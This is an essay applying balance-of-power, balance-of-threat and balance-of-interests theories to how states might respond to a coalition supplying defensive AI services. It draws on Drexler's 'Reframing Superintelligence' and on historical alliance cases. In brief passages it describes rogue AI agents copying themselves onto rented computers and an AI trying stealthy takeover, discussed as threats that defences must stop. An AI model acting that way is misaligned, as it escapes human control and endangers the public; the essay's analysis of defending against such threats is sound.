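# Balancing and bandwagoning: how states might respond to a coalition offering shared AI defence

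## The offer of shared AI defence and the answers states can give

Much of the study of international relations concerns how states decide whom to join, whom to resist, and when to stand back and let others act. States would face a new form of this choice if they were offered shared AI defence. Some proposals for a safe transition to advanced AI have a group of states build strong defensive AI services and supply them to any state that accepts the group's conditions. These services are AI systems that prevent, detect or stop attacks by governments, criminal gangs or rogue agents (AI systems that pursue harmful ends outside anyone's control). A group that makes this offer is an open coalition, meaning that any state that meets its conditions can join.

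The lead state supplies most of the coalition's AI capability. The rival power is the strongest state outside the coalition and can build comparable AI for itself. Nearly every other government starts as an uncommitted state, which has yet to choose a side. These states may hesitate to accept the coalition's protection because governments tend to care a good deal about who protects them.

### An example of the offer

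Suppose a lead state and four partners open a joint defence service, and a country of twenty million people, with no large AI developer of its own, considers joining. As a member, it would get AI systems that find and repair flaws an attacker could use in the software behind its hospitals, power grid and ministries. Other systems would read genetic sequences from sewage and hospital samples and raise an alarm when a pathogen looks engineered. A third group would watch data centres and network traffic for rogue agents, such as a model that has copied itself on to rented computers, and help shut them down.

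The models would run in data centres in the lead state, whose engineers would maintain them. A board with a seat for every member would set the rules for their use, and each member's own officials would decide whether to install a repair or act on an alarm. In return, the new member would open its networks to the coalition's systems, admit inspectors to its largest data centres, hold its AI companies to the coalition's safety rules and pay a share of the costs.

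Outsiders see much less. They can read the treaty, count the members and watch the data centres going up, but they cannot see how capable the models are or what else the lead state does with them. This matters because somebody could exploit the flaws that a system finds for repair, and some of those flaws are quite possibly in software that the outsiders' own ministries run.

### Drexler's argument for preparing early

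Section 32 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, sets out the idea of putting strong defences in place before dangerous AI agents appear. Drexler pictured advanced AI as a growing range of services, systems that perform particular tasks such as translation or engineering design, whereas much earlier writing had pictured a single mind with goals of its own. One of the services would be developing new services, so the whole range could reach a superintelligent level, far beyond human ability, before anyone built a powerful agent that acts on its own goals. The world could use that interval to prepare. Drexler argued that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share human values, because those agents would be unable to take over by physical means.

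Drexler's preparation has four steps. The first is a design contest, run largely in simulation, between AI-assisted attackers (the "red team") and defenders (the "blue team"). The simulated physics would favour the attackers, to avoid missing a threat, while the proposed defences would have a very large advantage in resources. The aim would be to learn under what conditions the defence wins by a wide margin. The second step is to build and deploy the resulting defences early, with more equipment and computing power than they should need. The third is surveillance of physical things, which has to gather enough information to put a reliable upper limit on the dangerous capabilities that any untrustworthy actor could possess. The fourth is security measures that stop a threat before it matures. Drexler concedes that crude measures might require strong interventions or tight limits on the physical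 resources people may hold, though he expects better designs to need only milder ones.

The argument depends on a condition that Drexler calls "unopposed preparation", but he never says whose opposition is absent. Under that heading, he argues that a civilisation with such AI could mobilise enormous resources for its own safety. He adds that a superintelligence arriving in a prepared world would have no "superpower", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an ability in which one agent far exceeds the rest of the world combined. Since Drexler also argues that services can come before agents, and speaks of defence against a "subsequent takeover", the phrase is best read as covering the period before hostile AI agents exist to oppose the preparation.

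Drexler leaves the question open for rival governments, which already exist. He sets aside the "thorny, path-dependent questions" of human perceptions and objectives, and closes by asking how the perceived interests of powerful, risk-averse actors might align well enough to carry the transition through. He is firmer about a scenario in which one AI agent takes control of the world to run it by human values. He expects powerful actors to oppose the agent preemptively and effectively, even if it tries to proceed by stealth. He thinks defensive services can provide physical security without provoking such opposition.

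That may be right if the services are impartial, as Drexler stipulates. A coalition is a harder case, which section 32 does not cover. If the coalition monitors only its members, a rogue agent can grow undetected in a non-member's data centres. If it also monitors non-members without their consent, they will probably treat that as a hostile act, and they would object even more to limits on their physical resources. A coalition would therefore need existing states not to oppose it, which is harder to secure than the absence of opposition from enemies that do not exist.

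In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) said that effective and genuinely defensive systems would provide an "exit door" from arms races, and he wanted policies that both the American military and the Chinese Communist Party could accept. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) discussed "structured transparency", under which a state reveals a limited, verifiable set of facts about its military capabilities and keeps the rest secret. In the invented example, this would mean letting the rival power check that the flaw-finding systems only repair flaws. A working check would remove one good reason for opposing the coalition, but its reliability and the trust it requires are serious obstacles.

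### What states can do with the offer

The arms races that Drexler wants to leave behind come from the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined this as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. The problem hardly arises within a country, since a householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe. Jervis's example from international politics is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended.

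AI that repairs a member's own software is much like the window bars, which only protect. A private stock of unrepaired flaws in software used worldwide is much more like the navy, because it can also be used to attack. The coalition in the example could easily end up with both. Jervis also identifies a problem with this way out: a state that becomes invulnerable by being more powerful than most others can use that safety to exploit them. Even a perfect shield with no offensive use could therefore frighten the states that lack one. This is perhaps the best argument for opening the coalition to every state, including the rival power.

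A state that regards the coalition as a danger can balance, which means resisting a powerful or threatening side. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, distinguish internal balancing, in which a state arms itself and imitates its rivals' military advances, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances. Germany balanced internally when it built a fleet against Britain before the First World War. As an example of external balancing, Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliance* (1987) describes how France and Russia allied in 1892 and Britain and Russia reached an understanding in 1907. These alignments surprised Germany's leaders, whose own conduct had helped to create them. A rival power could likewise balance internally by spending heavily on its own defensive AI, or externally by organising a second coalition.

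To bandwagon is to align with the powerful or threatening side, from fear or for gain, as several East European states did with Germany in the 1930s. As Schweller (1994) explained in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, a great power's advances unite its neighbours against it if states usually balance, but attract more followers if they usually bandwagon. An AI coalition that expects followers will want to recruit quickly and visibly, which would alarm states if they tend to balance instead.

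Many governments will try to avoid choosing by hedging, which means keeping ties with both sides so as not to depend on either. In the newsletter *Some Thoughts about Power*, Preble gives Poland as a current example. Its prime minister, Donald Tusk, has publicly questioned American security guarantees and urged the European Union to strengthen its mutual defence, while the country buys more weapons from South Korea. This is a mild case, since Poland is dividing its reliance among friendly partners. An uncommitted state would be hedging in the full sense if it took cyber defence from the coalition and pathogen detection from the rival power.

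Finally, a state can pass the buck, leaving others to resist a threat. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) takes its example from Kenneth Waltz, the leading modern theorist of the balance of power. When Hitler's army occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's occasion to take the lead, and some leaders in both countries went on hoping that Germany and Russia would wear each other out. The temptation to pass the buck could be stronger with rogue AI agents, because if the coalition shuts down a dangerous system, non-members are safer too, even though they contributed nothing.

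Waltz's balance-of-power theory holds that states tend to combine against concentrated power, so the lead state's strength is reason enough for them to resist. Walt's balance-of-threat theory holds that states combine against the greatest threat, which depends on distance, offensive capability and perceived intentions as well as power. On this view, a very strong coalition could still attract members if it looked less dangerous than the other threats they faced.

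### Two reasons for joining

Suppose two uncommitted states sign the coalition's treaty on the same day. Country A fears rogue agents and knows it cannot stop them alone. Country B fears the coalition. It joins because it expects that, if it stays outside, its trade will come under pressure and foreign AI systems will probe its networks. Both states open their networks, admit the inspectors and pay their share. An observer with only the list of members could not tell them apart, but Country A is balancing against rogue agents with the coalition as its ally, while Country B is bandwagoning by joining the power it fears.

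Calling Country A's choice "balancing" stretches the term a little, because Walt wrote about threats from states and a rogue agent is not a state. The political scientist Steven David, whose work Schweller discusses, stretched it in a similar way. He argued that leaders of fragile states balance against internal enemies as well as foreign ones, and may side with a lesser adversary to hold off a greater one. He called this omnibalancing, and cited Egypt's turn to the United States and Ethiopia's turn to the Soviet Union in the 1970s as cases. He argued that neither government was appeasing the threat it feared most. Many states might likewise join an AI coalition despite distrusting the lead state, because rogue agents worry them more.

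The two motives lead states to act differently when circumstances change. If the lead state loses its technical edge and the rival power draws level, Country A still faces rogue agents and has strong reason to help the coalition recover. Country B has to ask again which side is more dangerous to offend, and it may well switch sides just when the coalition most needs members. If instead the coalition grows stronger while the danger from rogue agents fades, Country B stays and is, if anything, more obedient. Country A has lost its reason for belonging and may start to wonder whether the coalition itself is now a threat.

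A state may also join from fear of the rival power. This too is balancing, and its loyalty should last as long as the rival looks dangerous. But if the coalition is open, the rival may also apply to join. Country A would welcome that, because it closes the largest gap in the defence against rogue agents. A member that had joined for protection from the rival would then share the board with it, and the rival would have a say over the systems that guard that member's networks. Paul Schroeder, a historian whom Walt cites, described alliances that accommodate a threat through a "pact of restraint", and others that give great powers a tool for managing weaker states. An AI coalition that included the rival could become either of these, even though some of its earlier members had joined for neither purpose.

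Fearful members also need more assurance than the others that the lead state will not turn on them. Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, observed that to ally with the dominant power is to trust in its "continued benevolence". Jervis explains that such trust is difficult because leaders cannot bind their successors, and a state that is content today may not be content later. According to Wikisum's *Walt*, a student summary of the 1987 book, Walt argued that balancing alliances are credible without much effort because each member is defending itself, while in a bandwagoning alliance the stronger state has to make a sacrifice to show that it will not turn on its partner. For the lead state, that could mean giving Country B a veto over how the systems behave on Country B's networks, or a copy of the models that the lead state cannot switch off. Country A would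 no doubt like these things too, but it has a reason to stay without them.

Schweller would object that fear explains only some of these choices. In his view, states balance to protect what they have but usually bandwagon to gain something they want, even when nothing threatens them. A government might join an AI coalition mainly for the data centres, contracts and standing that come with membership. The rival power is then well placed to draw it away with a better offer. Walt found that foreign aid is not by itself a powerful cause of alignment and seldom gives the donor much leverage. If AI services work as aid has, a coalition that recruits by generosity alone may gain many members but little influence over them.

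A planner would therefore like to know each member's motive before a crisis. Governments rarely announce that they have joined out of fear of their new partners, but the terms they bargain for may reveal their motives. A state worried about rogue agents would probably ask for fast service and wide coverage, and a state worried about the coalition would probably ask for vetoes, exit clauses and limits on the lead state, though most will ask for some of each. Guessing wrong can do serious damage. France went to war with Prussia in 1870 confident that Austria-Hungary would soon join in on its side, and much of French strategy collapsed when the Austrians stayed neutral.

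## What makes a state balance or bandwagon

In 1870, France misjudged what another government would do. Theories of alignment are meant to improve such guesses by identifying what governments respond to. Kenneth Waltz argues that they respond to power, Stephen Walt that they respond to threats, and Randall Schweller that their response depends on their own goals. These theories give quite different, sometimes opposite, forecasts of how states would respond to a coalition that supplies AI defence.

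### Waltz on power

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) starts from anarchy, which in this field means only that no government stands above states to protect them. Each state therefore has to secure its own survival before it can safely pursue wealth or influence. Its first concern is to keep its position relative to other states, so it worries most about whoever is strong enough to take that position away. Smaller states that are free to choose will therefore join the weaker side, where they are "both more appreciated and safer" (quoted in Schweller).

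In the same sentence, Waltz adds that the weaker side must be able to gather enough strength to deter an attack. Schweller omits this condition, but *Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988) quotes it in full. By this reasoning, states would turn to the rival AI power only if it could offer a defence that works, however uneasy the lead state's strength made them.

Schweller doubts that the weaker side is safer. In 1936 Mussolini expected to get more from Hitler, who supported his ambitions in the Mediterranean, than from the weaker coalition of Britain and France. Italy suffered heavily for choosing Germany, but Schweller attributes this to American entry into the war, which put Italy on the weaker side. This is a single case, and Italy wanted territory, so it was not the security-seeking state that Waltz describes.

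Christensen and Snyder point out that Waltz was explaining properties of the whole system, such as how balances of power keep forming, while other scholars have applied his ideas to practical policy questions. Forecasting what one country will do therefore stretches his theory, and *Balancing on Land and at Sea* argues that the theory does not apply universally. A few states could join the strongest AI power without contradicting the theory, but a lasting coalition of nearly all states around that power would be much harder to explain.

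### Walt on threat

Lopsided coalitions have existed, and Walt used them to argue that power cannot fully explain which side states join. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. After Russia left and the United States joined, the share opposing Germany and Austria reached 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Russia together outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1. In 1950 the United States produced roughly 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet the United States built the larger alliance. None of this would have happened if states simply joined the weaker side. Walt explains the alignments in the world wars by arguing that Germany, though weaker in the end, behaved in ways that made it more dangerous.

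In Walt's theory, the danger a state poses depends on its aggregate power, its geographic proximity, its offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions appear. Schweller calls the threat the "product" of these four factors, while Walt, in his abstract, calls it a function of them. If the factors were multiplied, a state with no aggressive intentions would pose no threat however strong it was. Walt gives no formula or weights, and he concedes that a "balance of threats" would be hard to measure, though he adds that the balance of power is too. An analyst can therefore be tempted to decide which factor mattered after seeing what the state did.

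Defining balancing and bandwagoning by threat instead of power also changes which states count as doing each. Waltz says a state bandwagons when it joins the stronger coalition, while Walt says it bandwagons when it aligns with the source of danger, whether or not that side is stronger. A government that joined the United States in 1950 because it feared the Soviet Union was therefore bandwagoning by Waltz's definition and balancing by Walt's. The same would be true of a state that joined the strongest AI coalition because it feared the rival power.

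Walt thinks bandwagoning is fairly unusual. As Schweller summarises him, states balance most often when they are strong, when credible allies are available, and when the outcome of a war is still uncertain. If any of these conditions is missing, bandwagoning becomes somewhat more likely. A weak state can add little to either side but can suffer badly for provoking the stronger one, and without allies it would have to resist alone. Walt gives appeasement as one motive for bandwagoning: a government joins the threatening state in the hope that it will attack someone else. This makes sense only if the government believes the threat can be appeased, so one that expects to be attacked whatever it does may as well resist.

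*Grand strategy*, McCallion's (2024) explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, describes why states dislike bandwagoning. A stronger power may first ask a weaker one to follow its foreign policy. Later it can interfere at home, install a puppet government or invade, and by then the weaker state has no independent means of resisting. McCallion wants the United States to cut its alliance commitments, a position that is easier to defend if threatened states will balance without American help. Walt drew a similar lesson in the *Introduction* to his 1987 book, where he called the burden of American security "relatively light". Having a policy in mind doesn't make either writer wrong, but it is a good reason to look closely at the evidence.

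### The Middle Eastern test

Walt's main evidence in *The origins of alliances* is a study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. It runs from the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance against the Soviet Union, to the Camp David Accords between Egypt and Israel.

Under Walt's definitions, a state is coded as balancing if it allied with others against the main threat it faced, and as bandwagoning if it aligned with the source of that threat. He wanted to look at states' preferences as well as their actions, since a weak state may have had little choice. In a later article he listed signs of bandwagoning: the weaker state makes the larger concessions, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates illegitimate acts by its ally.

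Walt found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. Shared ideology was a weaker motive, and he judged that many alliances that looked ideological were also cases of balancing. Some ideologies drove their followers apart. Political penetration, the attempt to steer another country's politics from within, did little by itself to produce alignment. Schweller grants that none of Walt's critics had surveyed the Middle East and Southwest Asia as extensively.

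Schweller still thinks that Walt's test "stacks the deck" in favour of balancing. Every state in the regions Walt examined faced an external threat throughout the period, and under his definitions a state without such a threat can neither balance nor bandwagon. The test therefore leaves out unthreatened governments that join the stronger side for land or money. Schweller borrows an image from Arnold Wolfers, an earlier theorist, of people running for the exits of a burning house. Their behaviour tells us very little about what people do when there is no fire. A harder test would be whether states that nobody directly threatened balanced anyway, to protect their long-term security.

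This objection seriously weakens Walt's broad claim that balancing predominates in international politics. It does much less to weaken the narrower claim that states under serious threat usually resist. But the narrower claim is hard to test, because an analyst must first decide which threat was the main one. Schweller accepts that a fragile government which sides with a lesser enemy against a worse one fits Walt's theory. An analyst who looks hard enough can nearly always find something worse that the government feared, and then almost any alliance counts as balancing.

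*Unity in Action* also criticises Walt's idea of threat. It applies factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups in data, to records of events between Middle Eastern states, and concludes that ideology mattered more to the alignments against Israel than Walt allows. The disagreement is partly about how to classify alliances, because an Arab government may have opposed Israel out of fear of attack or belief in the Arab cause, and the alliance would look the same either way.

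### Schweller on gain

Schweller's own theory, balance of interests, brings back the states that Walt's test leaves out. Let *x* be the costs a state will pay to gain what it wants, and *y* the costs it will pay to defend what it has. Its interest is then *x* − *y*. A state that would pay 2 to gain and 7 to defend scores −5 and is satisfied with the status quo. With the numbers reversed it scores +5 and is revisionist, meaning that it wants to change the existing order and will use force to do it. Schweller sorts states into four types:

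- Lions pay high costs to keep what they have and little to get more. They are usually satisfied great powers, and they balance, or pass the buck if they think someone else will do the work.
- Lambs pay little for either purpose. They appease, follow whatever looks like the winning trend, or keep their distance from states in more immediate danger.
- Jackals pay a lot to defend what they have and even more to gain. They dislike risk, so they follow a stronger state and share its winnings.
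- Wolves want what they lack far more than they value what they have, and will gamble everything to get it. They lead the bandwagon that jackals join.

The subtraction loses some information. A state with *x* and *y* both at 1 scores zero, and so does a state with both at 8, even though the first would barely fight and the second would fight hard. We need both numbers to tell a lamb from a jackal. Schweller distinguishes them clearly enough in his descriptions, but the distinction is lost when he places all four types on a single line.

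Schweller gives many examples of states that aligned for gain. In 1805 Napoleon promised to increase the power of Bavaria's ruling house, and Bavaria supplied 20,000 troops. Germany's victories in May 1940 persuaded Japan to give up neutrality, under the slogan "Don't miss the bus". Technology could also attract states, and Schweller claims that Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, won the Soviet Union more followers than its military pressure ever could. Perhaps the most useful example for a coalition open to new members is Turkey in 1945. Turkey wanted to stay neutral, but the Allies had decided that only countries that had entered the war by 1 March could attend the United Nations' organising conference. It declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February. An AI coalition might well attract members quickly if it set a similar deadline for joining as a founding member.

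These cases show that states bandwagon for gain often enough to take seriously, but we cannot infer a rate from them because Schweller picked them from five centuries of history and did not count the states that declined similar offers. He describes his claim that bandwagoning is more common than Walt and Waltz suggest as a belief.

Schweller argues that alignment depends more on whether states' political goals are compatible than on imbalances of power or threat. He predicts that satisfied states will join a coalition that defends the existing order, even when it is already the stronger side, and that dissatisfied states will gather around a rising challenger. He thinks it is a mistake to pressure states into joining, because a state that joins unwillingly will leave at the first opportunity. Willing followers may leave too. Walt argues that if states do bandwagon, empires are easy to build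 but fragile, because a minor setback can start a wave of defections.

### Walt's four factors and AI

Walt's theory is the easiest of the three to apply in detail because it lists the factors a government should consider. Walt meant these factors for armies and navies, and some apply to AI better than others.

Aggregate power applies fairly well to AI, where it would include computing capacity, chips, electricity, skilled people, money and the models themselves. Outside states would mostly consider the lead state's share, since four small partners add votes and data centres but little capability. That power would make the coalition both attractive and frightening, because a service good enough to stop a capable rogue agent would need very strong AI, which the lead state would own. The American alliances of the Cold War show that a large lead need not drive partners away, but their members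 were also worried about the Soviet Union.

Proximity is harder to apply to cyberattacks. Armies lose strength over distance. An E-IR review of Dylan Motin's work notes that even a very strong country may be unable to do much damage far away, while a weaker one next door can put a state's survival at risk. But an attack on hospital software takes about as much effort from another continent as from the next country. Proximity in this case depends on access, meaning how much of a country's software, networks and data the other side can already reach. By that measure, the new member in the earlier example moves closer to the lead state by joining, because it opens its networks and lets foreign engineers maintain the systems that guard them. A country cannot choose its neighbours in Walt's theory, but it can partly choose who has this access, and refusing the offer is one way to limit it.

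Geography still matters, because a rival power can close a border, cut a cable or move troops much more easily against a neighbour than against a country an ocean away. The coalition's cyber defence will not stop a rival from blockading a neighbour to punish it for joining. Rogue agents, by contrast, have no home territory and could reach every connected country, so distant states may share a fear of them that they would not have of any particular army.

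Walt's list works worst for offensive capability. An outside government can count warships or tanks and reasonably estimate what they could do, but data centres and electricity use give it only a rough idea of how much AI the coalition can run. The systems in the example also differ in how offensive they are. Reading genetic sequences to detect an engineered pathogen is mostly defensive. Shutting down a rogue agent on a computer in another country may require breaking into that computer, which is an attack by any normal definition, even if everyone welcomes the result. It is also hard for a state to prove its strength by demonstrating a secret software flaw, because it will probably lose the use of the flaw once the software's owner fixes it.

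Outside states can judge the coalition's offensive capability only in part, by inspection or inference. Jervis's work on whether states can tell offensive from defensive weapons covers the general problem. A government that cannot see the capability will probably assume the worst that the coalition's computing power would allow, or rely on its opinion of the lead state. Either way, its estimate of offensive capability then depends on the other factors.

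A state's choice therefore depends mostly on how it perceives the coalition's intentions. The coalition can influence that perception through its rules on whether members can leave without losing the repairs already made, whether outside applicants get a fair hearing, and whether the board can refuse an operation that the lead state wants. Governments will also look at what the lead state does elsewhere, including its trade threats and its record of spying on friends. They may also exaggerate their fears to get help. Walt cites a French official at the World Bank who, early in the Cold War, wanted to keep up the "Communist scare" because it brought American help. A state that wants more AI services has a similar reason to sound frightened of the rival power or of rogue agents.

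Walt is not very worried about states' misperceptions, because he thinks events correct them. He says the sluggish response to Nazi Germany ended once Hitler's aims were clear. This is less reassuring for AI, because the event that corrects the mistake may be an attack if a capability stays hidden until someone uses it.

### Forecasts for three states

The table assumes that the lead state has the strongest AI in the world and that the rival power comes second.

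| State | Balance of power | Balance of threat | Balance of interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neighbour of the rival power | Sides with the rival, if the rival's defence works | Joins the coalition if it expects real help, and otherwise accommodates the rival | A lamb accommodates the rival or keeps its distance; a jackal takes the better offer |
| Middle power with its own AI industry | Strengthens its own AI and leans to the weaker side | Joins whichever side looks less dangerous | Joins if it likes the existing order, and otherwise sells its support |
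| Rival power | Opposes the coalition | Opposes it if it looks dangerous, but may cooperate against a worse threat | Can live with it or join if satisfied; opposes it if revisionist |

Waltz and Walt disagree most sharply about a small state that neighbours the rival. Waltz would see the distant lead state as the problem because it is the strongest, while Walt would see the rival as the problem because it is close enough to invade. A defender of Waltz could reply that the rival is the strongest power in the region, but that makes distance part of the theory, as Walt wanted.

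In 1946, Soviet troops were still in northern Iran, where separatist republics had appeared. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried to accommodate Moscow. He agreed to an oil deal, conditional on a complete Soviet withdrawal and the approval of parliament, which later rejected it. In August he invited three members of the communist Tudeh party to join his cabinet. Meanwhile, he and the Shah kept asking the American ambassador what help they could expect, and got cautious answers. Qavam expelled the Tudeh ministers in October anyway, before the United States announced a sale of military equipment on 28 October. Walt concludes that American credibility had little to do with Iran's interest in balancing, but he reports that in a number of accounts, the ambassador's private encouragement was crucial. If those accounts are right, Iran acted when it thought it had an ally, which fits Walt's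 condition about available allies better than his claim about credibility.

More recent cases are similar. Motin, in *Bandwagoning in International Relations*, finds that bandwagoning with China or Russia has been rare in contemporary Asia and Europe. He studies seven states that did it, including Armenia, Belarus, Cambodia, Myanmar and North Korea. According to the E-IR review, he examines how the severity of the threat, quarrels with third countries and the level of American support affected their choices. He also distinguishes complete alignment from looser accommodation for survival or for profit. An AI coalition would increase the support available to the neighbour, since it can deliver cyber defence over a network without sending soldiers, but it would do very little about the rival's army. A government that fears invasion more than hacking might reasonably take the rival's AI services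 and keep quiet, as Schweller's lambs do when they hope the danger will pass. McCallion gives Canada and Mexico as examples of sizeable countries that have long accepted a place in a great power's sphere of influence.

The middle power has more freedom. It is strong enough to affect the outcome and has its own industry to protect. Waltz would expect it to build up that industry and support the weaker side. McCallion suggests that it may first pass the buck, which he thinks many states prefer to do until a threat becomes serious. Walt's theory gives a clear answer only if one side looks more dangerous. Schweller's theory is most useful when neither does. It predicts that a middle power that does well under the existing order will join the coalition despite its strength, while a dissatisfied one will ask both sides for chips, contracts and market access before deciding.

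If a middle power joins the coalition, both Walt's and Schweller's theories could explain why. Their predictions differ if the rival later becomes less threatening, because Schweller would still expect a contented member to stay. Distrust inside the coalition could also affect how much a member contributes. In Niou and Zeigler's mathematical model, rivals allied against a common threat commit more resources in advance and free ride less, and the weaker allies commit a larger proportion of their resources than the stronger ones do. A middle power that joined while distrusting the lead state might therefore spend heavily on its own AI as well.

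Waltz's theory predicts that the rival power will build comparable systems and look for partners of its own, largely regardless of what the coalition does, because states balance against concentrated power even when it is used with restraint. On Walt's theory, the coalition's conduct can change how the rival responds. If rogue agents came to look more dangerous than the lead state, the rival could cooperate with the lead state for the same reason that capitalist and communist governments fought together against Hitler.

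Schweller would first ask whether the rival accepts the existing order. Under the Concert of Europe, the great powers managed the continent together after 1815. He argues that this was possible because they all accepted the settlement, and that it ended with the Crimean War, when a revived France no longer accepted it. A satisfied rival could belong to an AI coalition on similar terms. But applying to join would be weak evidence of satisfaction, since a revisionist rival would also want access to the board and a closer look at the models. Schweller admits that "status quo" and "revisionist" are "somewhat nebulous" terms, and the lead state would have to apply them before it knew how the rival meant to use its membership.

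## How often states have balanced against the strongest power

Walt took his evidence from one region over about twenty-five years, and Schweller picked his own cases. Other scholars have used much broader evidence to study how often states combined against the strongest power of their day. Their answers differ, partly because some studied only great powers while others included small states, and partly because states seem to react differently to armies than to navies.

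### Armies and navies

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Jack Levy and William Thompson examined whether great powers formed alliances against the leading power in two systems over the last five centuries, and how large those alliances were. In continental Europe, the leader was the state with the strongest land forces. In the global system of ocean trade, it was the state with the strongest navy and usually the strongest economy: the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States today.

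Counter-alliances were frequent in Europe but much rarer at sea. The more naval power the leading sea power held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it, which is the opposite of what Waltz would predict. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers with a smaller advantage. This suggests that a state that was only the strongest of several AI powers would face less balancing than one that seemed about to gain a permanent lead.

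The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reprints at length the two authors' explanation for the difference, which is that governments most want to protect their territory and their form of government. A large army can occupy a country, depose its leaders and impose a new political system. A navy can do little of this to another great power, and the leading sea power mostly wants markets. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but they would resent an invasion far more. In 1915 the British writer Norman Angell wrote that the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism" because the latter "does not encroach on social and political freedom and militarism does".

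This is encouraging for a coalition that supplies protection over a network, but many allies of the leading sea power had a more pressing enemy. According to the study itself, great powers ally with the leading sea power partly to get help against the dominant land power or another traditional rival. They also want access to its economy, or a share of the spoils when they expect it to win a war. Walt's theory explains the first of these motives as much as anything special about sea power does.

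Cost could also explain why so few states opposed the leading navy. *Sea Power*, a formal model supported by data on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, attributes the concentration of naval power to high fixed costs. A country has to pay for dockyards and large warships before its fleet can threaten anyone, so few countries try. If the expense deterred them, we can infer little from their restraint about whether they trusted the leader.

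The same model accounts for periodic bursts of naval arms racing, a form of internal balancing that does not show up in a count of alliances. AI also has high fixed costs, so it could easily follow this pattern. States might form hardly any alliances against the coalition while the rival power spends enormous sums on its own systems.

Levy and Thompson are cautious about extending the result, arguing in their 2007 paper that both systems had a distinctive set of arrangements that are "probably not generalizable to other systems". Applying the pattern to AI is therefore a guess, though a better-informed one than most.

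### Outside modern Europe

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined state systems other than Europe's and found that the record did not fit any theory in which systems tend towards balance. Balancing can seem natural from European history alone, because Europe had several great powers for centuries. A companion book, *Balance of Power in World History* (2007), contains eight case studies of balancing and failed balancing in pre-modern and non-European systems.

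Ancient China is a well-known case of balancing that failed. Seven large states competed for about two centuries before Qin conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. The others had formed alliances against Qin, but these kept falling apart, partly because Qin made separate deals with their members. Critics of Waltz could cite the resulting empire as evidence against him, though a defender could reply that the competition lasted a long time first.

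Eight case studies are enough to refute the claim that balancing reliably succeeds, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it fails. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, Nexon suggests that realists might be able to salvage only a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory. In a blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, he explains that this version separates the mechanisms Waltz described from the results he predicted. A planner who accepts it would expect a rival power to feel threatened by the lead state's strength, but could not predict whether an effective opposing coalition would form.

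### Schroeder's objection and the realist reply

Schroeder went further and doubted that balancing was the normal response even in Europe. In a 1994 article he examined 300 years of European politics and advised historians not to adopt neo-realism, the school Waltz's theory belongs to. The political scientists Colin and Miriam Elman replied in *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995), going through many of his cases.

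In several cases, states joined the stronger side for gain. After Peter the Great defeated the Swedish army, smaller powers sided with Russia mainly to get a share of Sweden's empire. William III, often remembered as the great opponent of Louis XIV, made a deal with him to divide the Spanish inheritance. Other states tried what Schroeder calls hiding, or keeping out of a conflict in the hope that the threat will pass. In the German crisis of 1785, some of the smallest states appealed to international law and tried to form a union of their own, because they could not stop Prussia or Austria by force.

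The Elmans accept that Schroeder has provided evidence that "in the aggregate, states do not balance", and that this contradicts one of Waltz's predictions. But they argue that Waltz's theory is only one version of neo-realism, whose core claim is that states respond rationally to outside dangers and opportunities, as a weak state does when it hides. They also cite Robert Gilpin, who expected long periods of dominance by one power, because weaker states see that a challenge would fail and wait until they stand to gain more than they lose.

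The Elmans' reply protects neo-realism by making it less useful for forecasting. If balancing, hiding and joining the winner are all rational responses to danger, the theory does little to help a government predict which one its neighbour will choose. The Elmans say that some evidence would count against their view, such as evidence that states chose policies that left them less secure than the alternatives would have, and they think Schroeder offers none. But such evidence is hard to produce, because it requires showing what would have happened under a policy that nobody tried.

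Schroeder's findings conflict less with Levy and Thompson's than they appear to, because Levy and Thompson studied great powers facing a state close to dominating the continent, while Schroeder also included small states and milder threats. Schroeder's evidence is therefore the better guide to how most uncommitted states would respond to a dominant AI power, and Levy and Thompson's to how the rival power would respond.

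The remaining disagreement is about motives. Schroeder argues that England fought France in the War of the Spanish Succession for colonies and trade, although its alliances alone would suggest that it was balancing.

### Why states fail to balance: the 1930s

Germany in the 1930s is the standard example of a threat that other states recognised but did not combine against in time. In April 1935, Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa and agreed to oppose further German breaches of the peace treaties. Two months later, Britain signed a separate naval agreement with Germany. By the end of 1936, Italy had moved towards the German side, and Belgium had given up its alliance with France and returned to neutrality. In the autumn of 1938, Poland and Hungary took parts of Czechoslovakia as Germany dismembered it.

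Part of the trouble was a collective action problem, in which everyone gains from a result but each would prefer that others do the work. A coalition that stopped Germany would have made Belgium safer even if Belgium stayed out, and joining could have brought the war to Belgium first. Since each government would benefit either way, it had less reason to contribute.

Buck-passing was more deliberate. In August 1939, the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, which gave Stalin territory in eastern Europe and left Britain and France to face Hitler. Stalin could also hope that a long war in the west would exhaust both sides. But France fell in six weeks in 1940, and Germany attacked the Soviet Union a year later.

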